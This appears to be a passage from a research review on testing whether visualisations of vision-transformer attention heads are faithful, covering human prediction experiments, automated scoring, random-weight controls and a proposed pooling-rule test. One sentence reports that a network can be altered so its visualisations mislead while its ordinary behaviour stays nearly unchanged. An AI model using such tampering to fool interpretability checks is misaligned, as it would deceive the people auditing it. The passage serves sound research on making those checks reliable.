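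Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that people could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. In one, people clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new photograph, and in the other they described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the last layers of six ViTs. For each feature, participants saw an image optimised with MACO and nine of the photographs that activated it most, with heat maps.

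| Model | Clicking score (chance = 50) | Confidence in descriptions (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 3.68 |

Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features but were worst at locating them and agreed least about what they were, so a picture can seem clear and still mislead. Participants saw both the optimised image and the photographs, so the study can't show how much each helped. The locations treated as correct came from heat maps, which are themselves estimates, although a second method of making the maps gave broadly the same ranking of models.

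The clicking task could suit heads better than the older task. A researcher could mark a query patch in a new photograph and ask people where the head attends from there. The attention pattern gives the correct answer directly, without an estimated heat map. People would have to learn the relation between the two patches, not just recognise the kind of scene.

### Replacing the participants with a program

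Human tests are expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) automated the two-photograph task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. Their program uses DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people, to compare each test photograph with both sets of reference images. For example, if one photograph has an average similarity of 0.7 to the strongly activating images and 0.4 to the weakly activating ones, the difference is 0.3. If the other photograph has similarities of 0.5 and 0.6, its difference is −0.1, so the program chooses the first.

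Across individual units, the program's score correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy. Noise in the human data would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. The researchers also used the program to pick units predicted to be unusually easy or hard in two convolutional networks, and tests with new participants confirmed the prediction. They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants.

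*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) automates the related judgement of how clearly a unit's example images share a theme, but a clear theme doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of the head's behaviour.

The two-photograph program would be easy to adapt to a head once the head had a target score. But it would share the weakness that Colin and colleagues found, and it also compares only the overall look of images. If a head links each object to whatever lies to its left, its top photographs may not look alike. The program would then rate the head as hard to interpret, even though its rule is simple.

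### The path through the network

An optimised image could score highly for reasons that have little to do with natural photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this on the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for one known class. If an optimised image for "cat" is a good guide to how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

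For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for two photographs of the same class ($\rho_{\text{same}}$), two photographs of different classes ($\rho_{\text{diff}}$), and an optimised image and a photograph of its class ($\rho_{\text{opt}}$). They then rescaled the last of these:

$$\frac{\rho_{\text{opt}}-\rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}}-\rho_{\text{diff}}} .$$

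The value is 1 when the optimised image resembles photographs of its class as closely as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 when it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does. For example, made-up correlations of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.23 give a value of 0.1.

The result was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Some difference in early layers is harmless, since an optimised image of a cat needn't have realistic colours, but the mismatch continued into layers that earlier work had linked to parts of objects. Passing the test would not prove that an image is reliable, because two inputs can produce similar activations for different reasons. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter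 it so that its visualisations are misleading while its behaviour on ordinary images stays almost the same.

A head has no class label, so a version for heads could use the head's top-scoring photographs in place of the class and photographs with middling scores in place of the unrelated images. The comparison would cover only the layers before the head. If the head is polysemantic, its top photographs may not resemble one another much, which would make the upper reference point too low.

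### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what a user can learn from any such image. They treat a unit as a function $f$ from images to numbers between 0 and 1. A perfect visualisation gives the user the images with the lowest and highest responses, along with the two response values. The user then has to predict $f(x)$ for a new image $x$.

Guessing halfway between the maximum and minimum responses is never wrong by more than half the range. The proof shows that no method of reading the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error, even if the user knows that the function is a neural network. For any function, there is another with the same two extreme images for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range. The user can't even be sure whether a new image's response is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

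A one-pixel image with brightness $x$ between 0 and 1 illustrates the problem. The functions $x^5$ and $x^{1/5}$ both have their minimum at black and their maximum at white, so their visualisations are identical, but at a brightness of 0.5 the first gives 0.03 and the second gives 0.87.

This result concerns guarantees, so optimised images may still help in practice, as they did in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues. It is also consistent with the sharp fall in accuracy when people had to judge less extreme photographs. The limit is tighter for heads, because even perfect knowledge of a pooled score would not show which tokens produced it.

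One response is to sample from a range of high-scoring images instead of looking for the maximum. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a diffusion model to draw images with probability proportional to

$$p(x)\,\exp(\beta\, s(x)),$$

where $p(x)$ describes natural images, $s(x)$ is the target score and $\beta$ sets how strongly the score counts. If two images are equally natural, have scores of 3 and 1, and $\beta$ is 1, the first is about 7.4 times as likely to appear. They applied this to features of DINOv3. With a head, the samples would still depend on how $s(x)$ pools its output.

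### Random-weight controls

A picture can also look convincing when it doesn't depend on anything the model has learned. An edge detector, for example, outlines the objects in a photograph without using a trained model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing a model's trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer backwards or in one layer at a time, and checking whether the heat map changes. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the weights do.

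Some ViT heat maps have passed randomisation tests. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that randomising the attention layers of a small DeiT destroyed its maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found little similarity between the maps of a modified ViT before and after randomisation. Both tests used maps for a whole model, so they don't show that a map for one head describes that head.

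The result can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used tasks in which several objects appeared together but only one determined the label. Two common gradient methods passed the control on these tasks, so it gave no reason to prefer either.

The most informative control for a head would randomise only its own four matrices and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The random head would still read trained features from the residual stream, so its top photographs might share a theme by accident. To pass, the real head's picture should differ from those of many random versions. It should also help people predict the real head's responses better than a random head's picture helps them predict that random head's responses. A difference between the pictures proves little by itself, because a picture that showed only noise would also change with the weights.

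A second control would change the head's internal axes without changing what the head computes, which should leave the picture the same. Images for a single value coordinate can fail this control. Images for the mean attention weight fail the first control because that mean never varies.

Labels derived from weights also need random controls. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) translated the singular vectors of a small language model's OV matrices into words and scored how coherent the words were. Most singular vectors were no more interpretable than those of random matrices, though a minority were much more so. One translation method also raised the random matrices' scores, so without the control it would have looked far more successful than it was.

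### Testing the pooling rule

None of these tests shows whether a picture depends on how the researcher pooled the head's output. The test below is a proposal, not a published method, and its numbers are invented. It uses one head, one output direction, and the same image constraints throughout:

1. Optimise one image for each pooling rule.
2. Score every image under every rule.
3. Rescale the scores so that different rules are comparable.

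If $x_a$ is the image optimised for rule $a$, $s_b$ is the score under rule $b$, and $t_b$ is the median of that score over real photographs, the rescaled value is

$$M_{ab}=\frac{s_b(x_a)-t_b}{s_b(x_b)-t_b} .$$

A value of 1 means the image scores as well under rule $b$ as the image made for that rule, and 0 means it scores no better than an ordinary photograph. The rescaling is necessary because the maximum over tokens is never lower than the mean.

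Suppose that the median photograph scores 1 for the mean, 3 for the maximum and 1 for the CLS token. The tables give the raw scores, with the rescaled values in brackets. Head A passes:

| Image optimised for | Mean score | Maximum score | CLS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9 (1.00) | 11 (0.80) | 8 (0.88) |
| Maximum | 8 (0.88) | 13 (1.00) | 8 (0.88) |
| CLS token | 8 (0.88) | 12 (0.90) | 9 (1.00) |

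Head B fails:

| Image optimised for | Mean score | Maximum score | CLS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 (1.00) | 6 (0.15) | 2 (0.13) |
| Maximum | 1.4 (0.10) | 23 (1.00) | 1 (0.00) |
| CLS token | 1.2 (0.05) | 9 (0.30) | 9 (1.00) |

For head A, all three images score close to the best under every pooling rule, so showing just one would lose little. For head B, the image for the maximum barely raises the mean and doesn't raise the CLS score. Head B may still have an understandable function, but describing it would take several images, each labelled with its pooling rule.

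A value above 1 would mean that the optimiser had failed on rule $b$, because it found a better image for that rule while optimising for another. Some overlap is also built in because the maximum is taken over tokens that include CLS. An image with a CLS score of 9 must therefore have a maximum of at least 9.

Repeating the optimisation from about ten random starts would show how large a difference has to be to matter. If images optimised for the mean reach anywhere from 0.8 to 1.0 of the best mean score, a value of 0.88 for an image optimised for another pooling rule is within the usual variation. The images also need comparing, because if six starts produce wheels and four produce ears, all with high scores, the head may have two functions that can't be seen in the table of scores.

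### Predicting unseen photographs

Head A could still pass with misleading images. A noise pattern that made the head's output large at every token would score well under all three rules but wouldn't show how the head responds to photographs. The final step is therefore to test whether each picture helps people predict the head's responses to real images that weren't used to make or choose it.

The earlier experiments suggest how to design this test. The photographs should come from the whole range of scores, not only the extremes, and each pair should show similar scenes so that people can't answer just by recognising the subject. One control group should see no picture, and another should see pictures of a different head. People who have seen the image for one pooling rule should also predict the scores under the others, to show whether the agreement between rules extends to real photographs.

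Distinguishing 67% accuracy from 60% at roughly the usual standard of evidence would take about 380 independent answers per condition. A head with several functions would need more answers, because an average could hide that a picture predicts one function well and another not at all. When people find a rule, researchers could test it with controlled changes to an image, as Luger and colleagues did with years in text.

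### What researchers have tested so far

Each kind of picture has faced some of these tests, but mostly on units other than vision heads.

| Kind of picture | Tests so far | Main gap for vision heads |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | Human prediction and the path test, both on convolutional networks | Human prediction and comparison of pooling rules |
| Top photographs | Human prediction for channels and ViT neurons; controlled inputs for language-model heads | Human prediction, with marked pairs of patches |
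| Attention heat maps | Random weights for whole-model maps; adding and removing pixels | Random weights for one head at a time |
| Phrases from head outputs | Ablation, image retrieval and random word vectors | Prediction of responses to unseen images |
| Images generated from head outputs | Ablation, on eight photographs | Repeated decoding and random vectors |
| Labels from weights | Edits with random directions as controls; random matrices in a language model | Labels for random matrices in ViTs |

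The phrases and weight labels have the most direct evidence on vision heads, which comes from the ablation and editing experiments. But that evidence is mostly for groups of labels, and it doesn't show whether a person could use any one label to predict what a particular head will do next.
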